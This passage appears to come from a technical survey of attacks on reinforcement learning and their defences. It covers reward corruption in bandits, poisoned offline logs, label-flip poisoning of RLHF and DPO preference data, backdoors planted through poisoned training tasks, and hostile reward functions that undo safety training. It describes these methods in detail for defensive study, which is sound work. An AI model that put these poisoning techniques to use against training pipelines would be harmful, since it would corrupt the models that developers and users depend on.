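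Chen and colleagues have a second algorithm, which defends against attackers who see the action first. It discards policies permanently, but only after allowing a much wider margin of error, so it keeps the best policy as long as C stays below roughly √(HT). Its regret bound is √T + C², even when the attacker changes only rewards. With C = 6,000, the second term is 36 million, which is consistent with the attack's success.

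A defender who can put a limit on C in advance can do better. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) studies a setting without changing states, where the learner chooses among K actions described by d features. The paper explains why an attacker who sees the action is so dangerous to learners that use importance weighting. If such a learner takes an action only 1% of the time, it multiplies that action's reward by 100 to make up for the missing observations, so a false change of 0.1 counts as 10.

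The CRW-FTRL algorithm has a regret of about √(dT log K) + dC, where C is the known corruption budget. The first term matches the best known rate without corruption, and the second is, apart from logarithmic factors, the smallest possible increase in regret from corruption. With d = 2, K = 2 and a budget of 6,000, the bound is about 13,000 over a million steps, ignoring constants and further logarithms. However, the learner has to stay cautious even if nobody attacks, and a defender who sets the budget too low loses the guarantee.

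### Learning from a corrupted log

A learner that works from recorded data can't retry a suspicious action to check it. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) states the usual model, in which the attacker can inspect all the data and alter a fraction q of the records however it likes.

The damage depends on coverage, meaning how well the log represents the states and actions that a good policy would use. Suppose the attacker can alter 1% of a log of 1,000 records. If the log contains only ten records of moving left from cell 1 of the corridor, the attacker can alter all ten, and no statistical method can recover the true value of that move. If it contains 200, the attacker can alter only 5% of them.

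According to *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024), the loss can have an almost optimal dependence on q, the corrupted share of the log, if the log covers everything well. Under weaker assumptions, the bound is proportional to √q, as it is in standard offline reinforcement learning, so a defender has to cut q to a quarter of its value to halve the bound.

*On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that every action has some chance of appearing in every state, and suggests providing this coverage by mixing random exploration into the policy that collects the data. However, each random action is likely to reduce clean return during collection, and may be unsafe on a physical system.

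With function approximation, a single record from a rarely visited region can greatly shift the learner's predictions. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) addresses this with uncertainty weighting, which gives less weight to records from regions with little other data.

In a simple case, a learner fits a straight line through the origin to 99 rewards recorded at position 1 and one recorded at position 10. Raising the distant reward by 1 changes the slope by 0.050, ten times as much as raising one of the others. Giving the distant record a weight of 0.1 reduces that change to 0.009, the same as for any other record. If the distant record is genuine, however, the lower weight makes the learner's predictions less accurate. In the full method, the weights and the uncertainty depend on each other, so the algorithm recalculates both until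 they are consistent. It then learns pessimistically, avoiding actions whose values are uncertain.

If the log is well explored and covers the best policy, the method's guarantee without corruption is as good as the ordinary algorithm's. In linear models, the extra loss from corruption is close to the theoretical minimum. UWMSG, a version for neural networks, clearly improved a leading offline algorithm when rewards or transitions were corrupted. This is some of the best evidence that a defence derived from theory can work in deep learning, but it doesn't show how well UWMSG would work against an attack designed for it. Such an attack could target well-supported records, which keep their full weight, although it would have to alter more of them. An attacker who can also edit the recorded states and actions could make a false region look well supported.

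The method also needs an estimate of how much corruption to expect. An online learner can test several guesses, as in the algorithm of Wei and colleagues, but the paper leaves open how to do this with a fixed log. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (2025) is later theoretical work on problems in which only a few of many features matter, and it contains no experiments.

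### Learning the attacker's margin over repeated rounds

A defender who faces the same attacker repeatedly can learn which guess at the attacker's margin works best. *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) models this as a repeated game. In each round, the attacker chooses a margin and poisons a complete reward function. The defender guesses the margin, works backwards as in the method of Banihashem and colleagues, and uses the resulting policy. The defender then learns that policy's true score. The attacker has an unlimited budget, observes how the defender chooses its guesses and adjusts its own choices.

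Their algorithm, Exp3-DARP, gives each guess a probability and raises the probabilities of guesses that turn out well. It then picks a guess at random using these probabilities, so the attacker can't simply choose a margin just above the current guess. Ignoring a constant factor, its regret over T rounds with D possible guesses is at most about √(T D ln D), or roughly 770 for 10,000 rounds and 20 guesses. A second algorithm does better if the true rewards vary randomly rather than in the worst possible way, and the defender sees both those rewards and the attacker's strategy after each round. Its regret grows only with the logarithm of T if the attacker's margin stays fixed.

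In a nine-state navigation task, regret grew steadily over 10,000 rounds for both an undefended agent and one that always guessed 0.5. An agent that ignored the poisoned rewards and learned only from past scores had to choose among 512 policies, and its regret began to level off only very late. Exp3-DARP had to compare only 20 guesses, and its regret leveled off much sooner.

Regret here compares the defender with one that uses the best single guess throughout, not with the best policy. If even the best guess leaves a policy far below the optimum, the defender can have low regret and still have large losses in every round.

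The defence also depends on knowing the attack's form. Nika and colleagues prove that if the attacker can switch between poisoning methods, any defender that doesn't know which one is in use can have regret that grows in proportion to T. A test that varies only the margin wouldn't reveal this weakness.

Some deep learning tests fall even further short of covering an attacker who knows about the defence. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) studies a deep reinforcement learning controller for a wireless network. The attack reverses or shrinks the reward whenever the agent is doing well, but it doesn't adapt to what a defence is doing.

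### Paying for genuine rewards

Exp3-DARP needs one true score per round that the attacker cannot alter. Any learner facing an attacker with no budget limit needs some trusted information like this. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021) studies how few checks are enough when a learner can verify the true reward of the action it has just taken. For example, someone might inspect a delivery in person instead of relying on the customer's rating. Checking every reward would defeat the attack but would be too expensive.

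A simple strategy for two actions is to check the reward of each one n times, then always choose the better one and ignore all further rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the two actions' average rewards differ by g, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of choosing wrongly to exp(−ng²). To bring this below one in a million, n must be at least ln(1,000,000)/g². When g = 0.5, this takes 56 checks per action, and the expected regret over a million steps is under 29, however much the attacker corrupts the rewards. For a run a hundred times as long, 74 checks per action are enough to make the chance of error a hundred times smaller.

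The number of checks depends much more on the gap. When g is 0.05, the learner has to check each action 5,527 times. The defender also has to know roughly how large the gap is, and the learner can't respond if the rewards later change. With many states, the learner has to reach each state and check every relevant action there, so the amount of work can rise quickly even when every gap is large.

A defender might prefer to keep using the ordinary rewards and check a few for tampering. The checks have to be unpredictable, because an attacker who knows when they will happen can leave those rewards alone. If the learner uses only checked rewards, the attacker has to corrupt the checking process or attack another signal, such as the learner's commands.

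## Securing rewards that come from human preferences or automatic checkers

The rewards used to train language models often come from people who compare answers or programs that test those answers, and an attacker may be able to influence both.

### From comparisons to rewards

It's hard to write a formula for a helpful answer. Developers therefore show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better and infer the rewards from the choices. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It usually relies on a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

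P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers.

Suppose ten people compare answers A and B, and eight prefer A. The reward gap that best fits these votes is ln(8/2) = 1.39 in A's favour. If an attacker flips four of the votes for A, the count becomes four to six and the gap becomes ln(4/6) = −0.41. The fitted reward is now higher for B, although neither answer has changed.

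In standard RLHF, developers fit a reward model to many such comparisons, then train the language model to earn high rewards from it. A penalty of strength β keeps the policy close to a reference policy. The best policy under this penalty is

π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) × exp(r/β)

If the reference policy gives A and B equally often and β = 1, the trained policy gives A four times as often as B before the attack, and B 1.5 times as often as A afterwards. With β = 0.1, it gives A about a million times as often as B before the attack, and B about 58 times as often as A afterwards. When the penalty is weak, a narrow majority for B in the corrupted votes can therefore make the policy give B almost every time.

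Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It rearranges the formula above to express the reward through the policy itself, then trains the policy on the comparisons. The loss for one comparison is

−log σ( β [ log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) ] )

where w is the preferred answer, l is the other one and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Flipping the label swaps w and l.

Researchers had studied corrupted preference comparisons in bandit problems by 2021, according to the literature review in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. From 2024, Rando and Tramèr, Baumgärtner and others poisoned the feedback for large language models in experiments. In 2025, Nika, Nöther and others analysed attackers who add comparisons and found that they may need to add a number proportional to the size of the original dataset. Some of this work planted backdoors, but *Poisoning-Based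 Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender with access to the model and enough labelled trigger examples can reconstruct a trigger planted through poisoned labels.

### Choosing which labels to flip

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* considers an attacker who can flip preference labels in a fixed dataset but can't add comparisons or edit answers. The attacker tries to make DPO produce a target policy by flipping as few labels as possible. The policies are log-linear, meaning each answer has a list of features and a probability proportional to exp(features · θ), where θ is a list of weights.

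Training converges where the gradient of the total loss is zero. For one comparison, let v be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the other, and let z be the number inside σ in the loss. The comparison contributes −βσ(−z)v to the gradient with its original label and βσ(z)v with the label flipped. Since σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, the flip always adds βv, whatever the weights are. The attacker can therefore calculate every flip's effect on the gradient without retraining. It computes g†, the clean gradient at the target policy, and looks for flips whose shifts add up to −g†.

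In the ten-vote example, with β = 1 and a single feature on which A exceeds B by 1, the gradient at the target gap of −0.41 is −8 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 = −4. Flipping a vote from A to B adds 1 to the gradient, so the attacker needs four flips to bring it to zero.

With many features, the shifts must also point in the right directions, and finding the smallest set of labels to flip is NP-hard. The paper offers two approximate methods. BMP-A flips one label at a time, each time choosing the one whose shift best matches the direction of the remaining target. BAL-A searches for a small set with lattice reduction, a technique for finding short combinations of vectors, but it is too slow for large datasets.

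Any successful attack needs at least (‖g†‖ − ε)/(2β) flips, where ε is the error the attacker tolerates in the gradient. Because g† is a sum over all comparisons, a dataset ten times as large with the same mix of labels raises this minimum about tenfold, much as Ma and colleagues found for recorded rewards. A more detailed condition rules out every attack with K flips if

(‖g†‖ − ε)² > B² (K + μK(K − 1))

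Here B is the length of the largest shift, and μ measures how closely the two most similar shifts align, from 0 to 1. With B = 1, ten flips cannot cancel a gradient longer than 5.3 if μ is 0.2, or 9.1 if μ is 0.8. Varied comparisons therefore make an attack harder. If the condition fails, an attack may or may not exist.

The experiments used Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset drawn from Reddit. A frozen language model, DistilBERT, turned the text into features, and the researchers trained only a log-linear policy on those features. They flipped 7 of 50 labels in one test and 10 of 401 in another.

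The experiments flipped labels at random and used the resulting policy as the target, so they test whether the methods can recover a known set of flips. The counts therefore don't measure how few flips a real attacker would need. When the two methods were compared on 50 pairs, both found all seven flips. On the larger set, BMP-A chose more labels outside the known set when the comparisons were similar, yet the resulting policy barely changed. Different sets of flips can thus have almost the same effect, so an investigator can't reliably infer from a policy's behaviour which labels an attacker changed.

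The attacker also has to know the features. If developers train a whole neural network, the effect of a flip changes as the weights change, so the calculation holds only near the target. With a separate reward model, the final policy depends on the reinforcement learning that follows as well. The earlier experiments are therefore better evidence of danger for full-scale language models than this theory is.

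### Training on labels that may be flipped

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026), by the same researchers, presents a defence based on the same calculation. Flipping a label reverses v but doesn't change its length, so a defender can calculate each comparison's potential impact, β‖v‖, without knowing whether its label is genuine. Their method, Trim-K, removes the K comparisons with the highest potential impact before training. A softer version gives them less weight. Either can include regularisation, an extra pull towards the reference policy.

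The defence needs no clean labels, but the defender must know an upper limit K on the number of flips. The theory also assumes a log-linear policy whose weights stay within a bounded region during training. Under these assumptions, for any K flips among N comparisons, the gradient differs from that of ordinary DPO on clean data by at most

(bias from removing comparisons) + Kδ/(N − K)

where δ is the highest impact left after trimming. Dividing by the curvature of the loss gives a limit on how far the weights can drift, however long training lasts.

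This guarantee doesn't show that trimming is better than no defense. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comparisons have an impact of 1, the rest have 0.2, and the attacker can flip 100. With trimming, the flips can shift the gradient by at most 0.022, instead of 0.1. But the paper's formula allows a bias of up to (100 × 0.2 + 100 × 1)/1,000 = 0.12, which is more than the 0.1 limit for an undefended learner. The same is true for any dataset, because the formula always includes the whole undefended limit. The actual bias may be much smaller, but a defender can't calculate it without clean labels, so experiments are needed to find out whether trimming helps.

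Yang and colleagues trained on 160,000 SHP comparisons with 48,000 labels (30%) flipped, again using a log-linear policy and a frozen language model. They call this a severe stress test, not an estimate of what real attackers do. The table shows each policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the policy that ordinary DPO learned from clean data, so lower values are better.

| Training method | Random flips | Flips with the highest impact | Targeted flips (BMP-A) |
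|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Regularisation only | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming only | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming and regularisation | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random noise | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trimming alone looks excellent against the highest-impact flips, but in that test it removes exactly the comparisons the attacker flipped. Against targeted flips it did worse than no defence, because it removed only 42% of them and discarded many genuine comparisons. Regularisation produced most of the improvement against targeted flips, and trimming added a little. WDPO, an existing method designed for training data that differ from the data seen in use, did slightly better than the two combined.

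The method that corrects for random noise was by far the best when the flips were random, the case it is designed for. Against targeted flips, however, its policy ended up nearly four times as far from the clean policy as the undefended policy did. A defender who tested only random errors would therefore have chosen the method in the table that performed worst against a deliberate attack.

The defences also move the policy away from the clean one when nobody attacks. Regularisation alone moved it by 0.069, and trimming 48,000 comparisons moved it by 0.018. In smaller tests on three datasets, all the regularised methods were further from the clean policy than ordinary DPO when the attacker flipped 5% of labels, but closer at 20% and 30%. These figures measure distance from a reference policy, so we can't tell from them whether the answers got worse. The attacker designed its targeted flips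 against ordinary DPO. An attacker who knew about the defence could avoid the comparisons that Trim-K removes.

### When a program gives the reward

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace human judgments with an automatic checker that compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against tests. Checkers make mistakes even without an attacker, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) brings together research on how those errors affect training. Even an accurate checker may not prevent an attack through the training tasks, since *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that poisoned tasks planted hidden behaviour in language models without any change to the checker.

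The attacker can also supply the reward function. Some companies train models for customers who supply both the tasks and the code that scores the answers. *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a service in which the provider generates the answers and updates the model, but the customer's system calculates the rewards and the provider has no control over the scoring. A customer who rewards harmful answers, deliberately or by accident, can undo the model's safety training.

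Their defence, published in November 2026, tests the reward function by giving it answers the provider already knows to be harmful. In the main experiments, the model writes 24 answers to each task. The provider replaces six of them with probes, which come from a separate model trained to give harmful answers. The customer's system scores all 24 without knowing which are probes. The provider then calculates

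d = (average reward of the probes) − (average reward of the other answers)

If d is negative, training continues as usual. If d is zero or positive, the provider reverses the sign of every reward in the group, which pushes the model away from the answers the customer rewarded. A reward function that gives the probes 8 on average and the other answers 1 has a d of 7, so the provider reverses its rewards. The provider never trains the model on the probes.

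An uncorrupted reward function can also fail this test. If the model is still bad at a task, every answer may get zero, which makes d zero. Early in training, the defence wrongly flagged up to 75% of harmless groups. This did little harm because the training algorithm learns only from differences between rewards in the same group, so reversing a group of zeros doesn't affect training.

In the main test, 20% of the tasks given to a small Qwen model were harmful and the rest came from a simple game, EZPoints. The model's harmfulness score rose from 6.75 to 28.6 without the defence but was 6.8 with it, and accuracy on the game didn't suffer. The defence also cut the score from 59.4 to 14.5 in AlfWorld and from 61.1 to 22.0 in WebShop, though results in these two environments varied widely between runs. The same language model supplied the attacker's rewards and graded the final harmfulness,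 so an independent judge would have given stronger evidence.

The defence missed fewer than 10% of the groups scored by a harmful reward function. Huang and colleagues also tried a defence-aware attack, in which the attacker guesses that the highest-scoring answers are probes and lowers their rewards. This raised the share of missed groups to about 30%, but the final harmfulness score was only 6.2. The attacker had also lowered the rewards for some of the model's own harmful answers, which undermined the intended training. With one probe instead of six, the score under this attack was 13.7, so using very few probes to save money is risky.

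That is only one defence-aware attack, and the paper's analysis implies that detection gets worse as an attacker gets better at telling probes from ordinary answers. A reward function could also encourage a kind of harm that the probes don't represent. The defence increased training time by 3.8% and GPU memory use by 46.7%, and the provider has to keep a deliberately harmful model under strict protection.

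### Checks on labels and reward code

None of these studies directly tests keeping records of where labels came from or labeling the same data more than once, so the argument for both defenses is based on how the attacks work.

A label-flipping attacker doesn't change the answers, so inspecting the text won't reveal the attack. A developer who records who gave each label and when, and keeps a protected copy of the original labels, can detect any flip made after collection. If an annotator was dishonest from the start, the developer can use the same records to find and review all of that person's labels.

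Having more people annotate the same comparison can expose a dishonest vote, provided the attacker doesn't control the new annotators. If 80% of people prefer answer A, a majority of five independent annotators will choose A about 94% of the time. If only 55% prefer it, that falls to 59%, so a vote that disagrees with the majority on a close comparison is poor evidence of tampering.

Checking every label this way would take a lot of work. In the targeted attack on SHP, the 30% of comparisons with the highest impact contained 42% of the flips. An audit of 1,000 comparisons from that group would find about 420 flipped labels, against 300 in a random sample of the whole dataset. The improvement is modest, and the other 58% of flips were outside the group, so an auditor should sample the remaining comparisons too. The auditor could skip the roughly 35,000 comparisons that had no impact under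 this policy.

For automatic rewards, developers should restrict who can change the scoring code, the expected answers and the training tasks, and require a second person to review each change. Protecting the code alone would not stop an attack through poisoned tasks. If a customer has to supply the reward function, the provider should keep control over generating answers and updating the model, since the probing defence depends on both.

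## Assessing and countering altered action commands

Genuine rewards can still mislead a learner if they come from actions it didn't choose, as when the corridor robot attributed the result of "left" to "right". An attacker who alters actions can only show the victim what some available action really does in the current state, so a good action can be made to look as bad as the worst one, but no worse.

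### Altering only the departures

Liu and Lai's exchange attack, the swap described earlier, requires many interventions because the attacker has to keep changing actions after the victim has learned the target policy π†. Their α-portion attack avoids this by leaving the target action unchanged. When the victim chooses any other action in state s, the attacker replaces it with π†(s) with probability 1 − α and with the worst action with probability α. The worst action is the one with the lowest Q†(s, a), the expected return from taking a and then following π† for the rest of the episode.

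Write V†(s) for the expected return from following π† throughout, and Δ(s) for the gap between V†(s) and the lowest Q†(s, a). Suppose π† already looks best to the victim from the next step onwards. Any non-target action then appears to be worth

(1 − α) V†(s) + α min Q†(s, a) = V†(s) − αΔ(s)

The target action still appears to be worth V†(s), so it also looks best at this step. Nothing follows the last step of an episode, so the argument can start there and work backwards to the first step.

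Let Δmin be the smallest gap in any state at any step. Each departure from π† costs the victim at least αΔmin in apparent return, and the total of these losses can't exceed its regret in the environment it sees. If its expected regret is at most R, then

expected changes ≤ expected departures ≤ R / (αΔmin)

The first inequality holds because the attacker intervenes only when the victim departs from the target policy. With R = 10,000, α = 1 and Δmin = 0.5, the attacker changes at most 20,000 actions on average, or 0.2% of the victim's actions over ten million steps.

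A regret of 10,000 assumes a very efficient learner. For ten states, five actions and episodes of ten steps, the earlier UCBVI formula allows a regret of about 224,000, ignoring constants. This raises the limit to 447,000 changes, or 4.5%. A single run can also exceed the average. If R is 10,000 and episodes last ten steps, the limit that holds with 95% probability is about 89,000 changes.

### Finding the worst action without a model

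An attacker who knows the environment does best with α = 1. Without that knowledge, the attacker must learn which action is worst, and LCB-H, the black-box version of the attack, does this while attacking. It sets α to 1/H, where H is the episode length, so when the agent chooses an action other than the target, LCB-H usually replaces it with the target action.

The attacker holds back because it has to estimate returns under π†, and it can learn about these only from the stretches of an episode that follow π†. It discards the other stretches and gives the rest more weight to compensate, multiplying the weight by H/(H − 1) each time it replaces another action with the target action. With H = 10, nine such replacements produce a weight of 2.6. If α were 1/2, the weight would be 512, and a handful of episodes would dominate the estimate.

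The attacker then subtracts a margin of uncertainty from the estimated value of each non-target action and sends the environment the action with the lowest result. The margin is wide for actions the environment has rarely received, so the attacker tries those too.

The proved limit on the cost is the white-box one with α = 1/H, plus a term for exploration:

307 S A H⁴ log(2SAT/p) / Δmin²

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, T is the number of steps and p sets the probability of failure. The term grows only with the logarithm of T, but it is large from the start. Liu and Lai simulated ten states in a ring, with five actions and a billion episodes of ten steps. Average rewards lay between 0.2 and 0.8, so Δmin was at most 0.6. The exploration term alone therefore comes to more than 12 billion changes, which exceeds the ten billion steps in the whole run.

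LCB-H did far better in experiments than its proof guarantees. Against three no-regret learners, including UCBVI, the numbers of changes and departures grew roughly with the logarithm of time, and the attack nearly matched the white-box attack with the same α. The general proof also assumes more about the victim than the white-box proof does. The environment seems to change as the attacker revises its estimate of the worst action, so the proof requires the victim to keep its regret low against the best policy for each separate episode. For UCB-H, a standard form of Q-learning with optimistic exploration, the paper proves a logarithmic bound without that assumption.

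### Targets that one signal can't force

All of this requires Δmin to be positive, meaning that in every state and at every step, some action must be worse than the target action. Otherwise, the attacker has no worse action to substitute.

That condition resolves an apparent contradiction with Rangi and colleagues, who prove that if rewards must stay between 0 and 1, an attacker who changes only rewards or only actions can't force some target policies. Their example has two states and episodes of two steps. The victim can stay or move to the other state, and the target policy is always to stay.

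| | Reward for staying | Reward for moving |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| State 2 | 0.6 | 1 |

The attacker may interfere only when the victim departs from the target. From state 1, staying twice earns a total of 0.5. If the victim instead moves to state 2 and then stays there, an attacker who controls the rewards can lower the reward for moving to 0, but cannot change the 0.6 for staying, because staying in state 2 follows the target. Moving therefore still appears to earn 0.1 more, which matches the shortfall given by the convex test described earlier.

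An attacker who controls the actions can either let the victim move, which earns 1.6 over the two steps, or make it stay, which earns 0.5. Making it stay only makes moving look as good as staying, and the attack fails because a tie isn't enough.

The Q† values, which assume that the victim stays on any later step, show why the earlier theorem doesn't apply:

| | Staying | Moving |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, first step | 0.5 | 1.6 |
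| State 1, last step | 0.25 | 1 |
| State 2, first step | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| State 2, last step | 0.6 | 1 |

Staying has the lower value in every row, so Δmin is zero. This target therefore falls outside the case Liu and Lai cover, in which every state has an action worse than the target's. The attack would become possible if the victim could also wait, earning nothing and remaining in the same state. Δmin would then be 0.25, and the attacker could force the victim to stay by turning every attempted move into a wait. An assessor should therefore look for harmful commands that the actuators would accept in each state, even if a trained policy would never use them.

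The impossibility result also depends on the rule against changing target actions. Without that rule, the attacker could swap "stay" and "move", but would have to change nearly every action. The policy is therefore unattainable only for attacks that change few actions.

The limit on rewards also matters. If the system accepted a reward of −0.2 for moving, moving and staying would earn only 0.4, and an attacker could succeed by changing rewards alone. Rangi and colleagues prove that without limits on the altered rewards, an attacker who doesn't know the environment can force any target policy this way. Rejecting rewards outside the valid range is therefore a simple defence that prevents an attacker who controls only the reward channel from forcing some target policies.

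### Changing the action and the reward together

An attacker who controls both action commands and rewards can force any target policy π† even when rewards must stay between 0 and 1, provided every target action earns a positive reward on average. Whenever the victim departs from π†, the attacker replaces its action with the target action and reports a reward of 0. The victim then moves as if it had chosen the target action, but gets no reward. In the example, a victim that tries to move from state 1 and then stays on the next step remains in state 1 throughout and earns 0.25 in total, compared with 0.5 for staying twice.

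Each departure adds at least μ_min, the smallest average reward of any target action, to the victim's regret R, so there are at most R/μ_min departures. With a regret of 10,000 and μ_min = 0.25, the attacker changes at most 40,000 actions and 40,000 rewards, and it needs no knowledge of the environment. If some target action earns only 0.001 on average, the limit rises to ten million, which would allow changes at every step of a ten-million-step run.

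For a learner whose regret grows like √T, both costs also grow like √T. No attack can guarantee success against every such learner with total corruption that grows more slowly than √T, because one of the robust algorithms of Chen and colleagues withstands that much. Attacks on particular learners can need much less corruption. Against UCB-H, for example, the cost grows only logarithmically.

Neither paper tests a defence, but one possibility is for the victim to read back the command that reached the motors and record the outcome under that action. Q-learning then updates the right entry, which removes the misattribution. The attacker can still prevent the victim from carrying out a particular action, but a learner that seeks out untried actions would keep requesting it, so the attacker would have to intervene each time. The readback has to travel over a channel that the attacker doesn't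 control, and it doesn't help against false rewards.

### Small shifts to a trained policy

An attacker can still alter each of an agent's commands after training. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* studies continuous commands, such as engine thrust, and compares two ways of allocating the same perturbation budget.

The myopic attack changes each command by at most b. Ideally, it would descend the gradient of the victim's true future reward, but the attacker doesn't know that reward, so it uses the victim's own network instead. It looks for a nearby command with a lower Q-value if the network computes Q-values, or one with a low probability under the policy if the network outputs action probabilities.

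The look-ahead attack has a total budget B for its changes over a window of H steps. The attacker runs copies of the victim and the environment forward to the end of the window, computes a desired change for each step, and divides the budget among the changes according to their sizes. It applies only the first change, subtracts its size from the budget, and plans again over the remaining steps. With B = 4 and H = 5, the myopic attacker can change every command by 0.8, while the look-ahead attacker can change one command by 3 and each of the others by 0.25.

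The main test used a simulated lunar lander, with ten episodes for each setting. With a budget of 3 over five steps, only the look-ahead attack reduced the reward. With a budget of 5, the myopic attack had a visible effect and the look-ahead attack did severe damage. Spreading the same budget over ten steps generally weakened both, and the difference between them shrank at larger budgets. The look-ahead attack also did more damage to simulated walking and running robots. A policy that survives the myopic attack may therefore still fail under a look-ahead attack with the same budget.

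The look-ahead attack applied most of its perturbation to the lander's vertical engine. In one episode the lander touched down safely, then took off again and hovered until time ran out, burning fuel. An assessor can use the attack to find which actuator most needs protection. However, this white-box attack is demanding because it requires the victim's network, access to the command channel and a simulator that reproduces the current state.

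### Training with an adversary at the controls

The best-known defence puts an adversary in the loop during training. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) propose two models of what that adversary can do. In the probabilistic model, it takes over with probability ρ at each step and chooses the action itself. In the noisy model, it always blends its own action ā into the victim's action a, and the environment receives

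(1 − ρ) a + ρ ā

Suppose the policy steers at 0.5, the adversary prefers −1 and ρ is 0.1. In the probabilistic model, the vehicle steers at 0.5 nine times out of ten and at −1 otherwise. In the noisy model, it always steers at 0.35. The probabilistic attack resembles an occasional shove, while the noisy attack resembles a steady force, such as the extra weight of a heavier robot.

The probabilistic model is easier to solve because the adversary's action doesn't depend on the victim's current choice. The risk of a takeover therefore affects the victim's best choice only through where the victim may be when a later takeover happens. For example, a robot might choose between a safe route worth 8 and a short route worth 10 that runs beside a drop for five steps, where any hijacked command ends the run with nothing. With ρ = 0.05, the robot survives all five steps with probability 0.95⁵ = 0.77,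 so the short route is worth 7.7 on average and the robust policy takes the safe one. This lowers its clean return from 10 to 8. With ρ = 0.01, the short route is worth 9.5 and the robust policy takes it.

In this model, the adversary can alter commands only at random times. A real attacker who can alter only a few commands could wait until the robot is beside the drop and then alter one, so training with ρ = 0.01 offers no guarantee against an attacker who alters 1% of commands.

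For small problems, Tessler and colleagues alternate between computing the victim's best policy against the current adversary and improving the adversary by one step. They prove that this converges for the probabilistic model, where the best policy never needs to randomise. In the noisy model, the best policy sometimes needs to randomise, because an adversary who can predict the exact command can choose the most damaging blend for it. Neither model has a guarantee when neural networks are used. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) applies the probabilistic model to learning over fixed-length episodes, with ρ as an upper limit on the chance of a takeover.

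In the deep learning experiments, the researchers tuned the settings on a simulated hopping robot and reused them on other robots. Both models beat the undefended learner, DDPG, on most tasks, with and without disturbances. The tests used random actions and altered body masses, so the results are better evidence about accidents and modelling errors than about deliberate attacks. On a pole-balancing task, the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary training. One of the researchers' two explanations is that the adversary was too strong for the victim to learn to balance the pole.

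*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in adversarial training more generally. A walking robot learns little if an aggressive adversary keeps knocking it over. Many algorithms also train two value networks and use the lower estimate. Under attack the two estimates diverge, so the lower one becomes systematically too low.

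Their method, RACER, penalises large disagreements between the two networks and gives the adversary the reward

−(r + risk)

where r is the victim's reward and the risk term rises when, for example, the robot's torso drops below a set height. The adversary therefore loses by attacking a robot that is already falling. On a running task, easing off in risky states led to higher and steadier returns than ignoring the risk, while attacking harder in those states destabilised training. This makes for a better training partner but a less realistic attacker, because a real one would have every reason to push a robot that was already off balance. A defender who trains this way should still test against an adversary without the risk term.

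### Optimising against the worst shift

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, do without a separate adversary. They let the attacker shift each component of a command by up to ε, and train a second value network to estimate the victim's return if it suffers the worst such shift at every future step:

Q_adv(s, a) ← r + γ × expected min over δ of Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ)

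Here a′ is the policy's next action and δ is the attacker's shift. The policy then maximises a weighted average of its ordinary value and its value under attack, with a weight of 0.4 to 0.6 on the ordinary value. When improving one value would reduce the other, the version based on the TD3 algorithm removes the conflicting part of each update.

This procedure converges to the policy with the highest worst-case return when the calculations are exact, but with neural networks it relies on a gradient search that may miss the worst shift.

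The table shows average returns for four simulated robots, first without an attack and then under the strongest attack tested. The researchers fitted that attack to each defence by training a new worst-case value network against its finished policy. The middle column shows the better result from the two models of Tessler and colleagues.

| Robot | TD3, no defence | Trained with an adversary | Worst-shift training |
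|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 → 719 | 705 → 56 | 6,228 → 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 → 740 | 2,616 → 1,070 | 4,725 → 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 → 621 | 2,865 → 806 | 3,618 → 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 → 2,941 | 1,461 → 676 | 12,088 → 3,228 |

Worst-shift training had the highest clean return on every robot, 12% to 24% above undefended TD3. Part of this gain may come simply from disturbing the robot during training. On HalfCheetah, adding random noise to the actions raised the clean return to 11,167, a gain more than half as large as that from worst-shift training.

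The gains under attack are less certain. The improvement over undefended TD3 is very large only on Ant. On HalfCheetah it is 287 points, while the two returns being compared each have a standard error of over 400. The defended policies still lost between 54% and 75% of their clean return. A version based on PPO held up much better on Hopper, where the return fell from 3,413 to 2,575, so the base algorithm can matter as much as the defence.

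Training with an adversary reduced clean return by 87% on Ant and 85% on HalfCheetah, whereas the original paper reported gains on most tasks. The original comparison was with DDPG, while this one is with its stronger successor, TD3. Differences in tuning may also have contributed. Anyone who adopts adversarial training should measure its clean return on their own task against the best undefended learner available.

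### Correcting commands on their way to the motors

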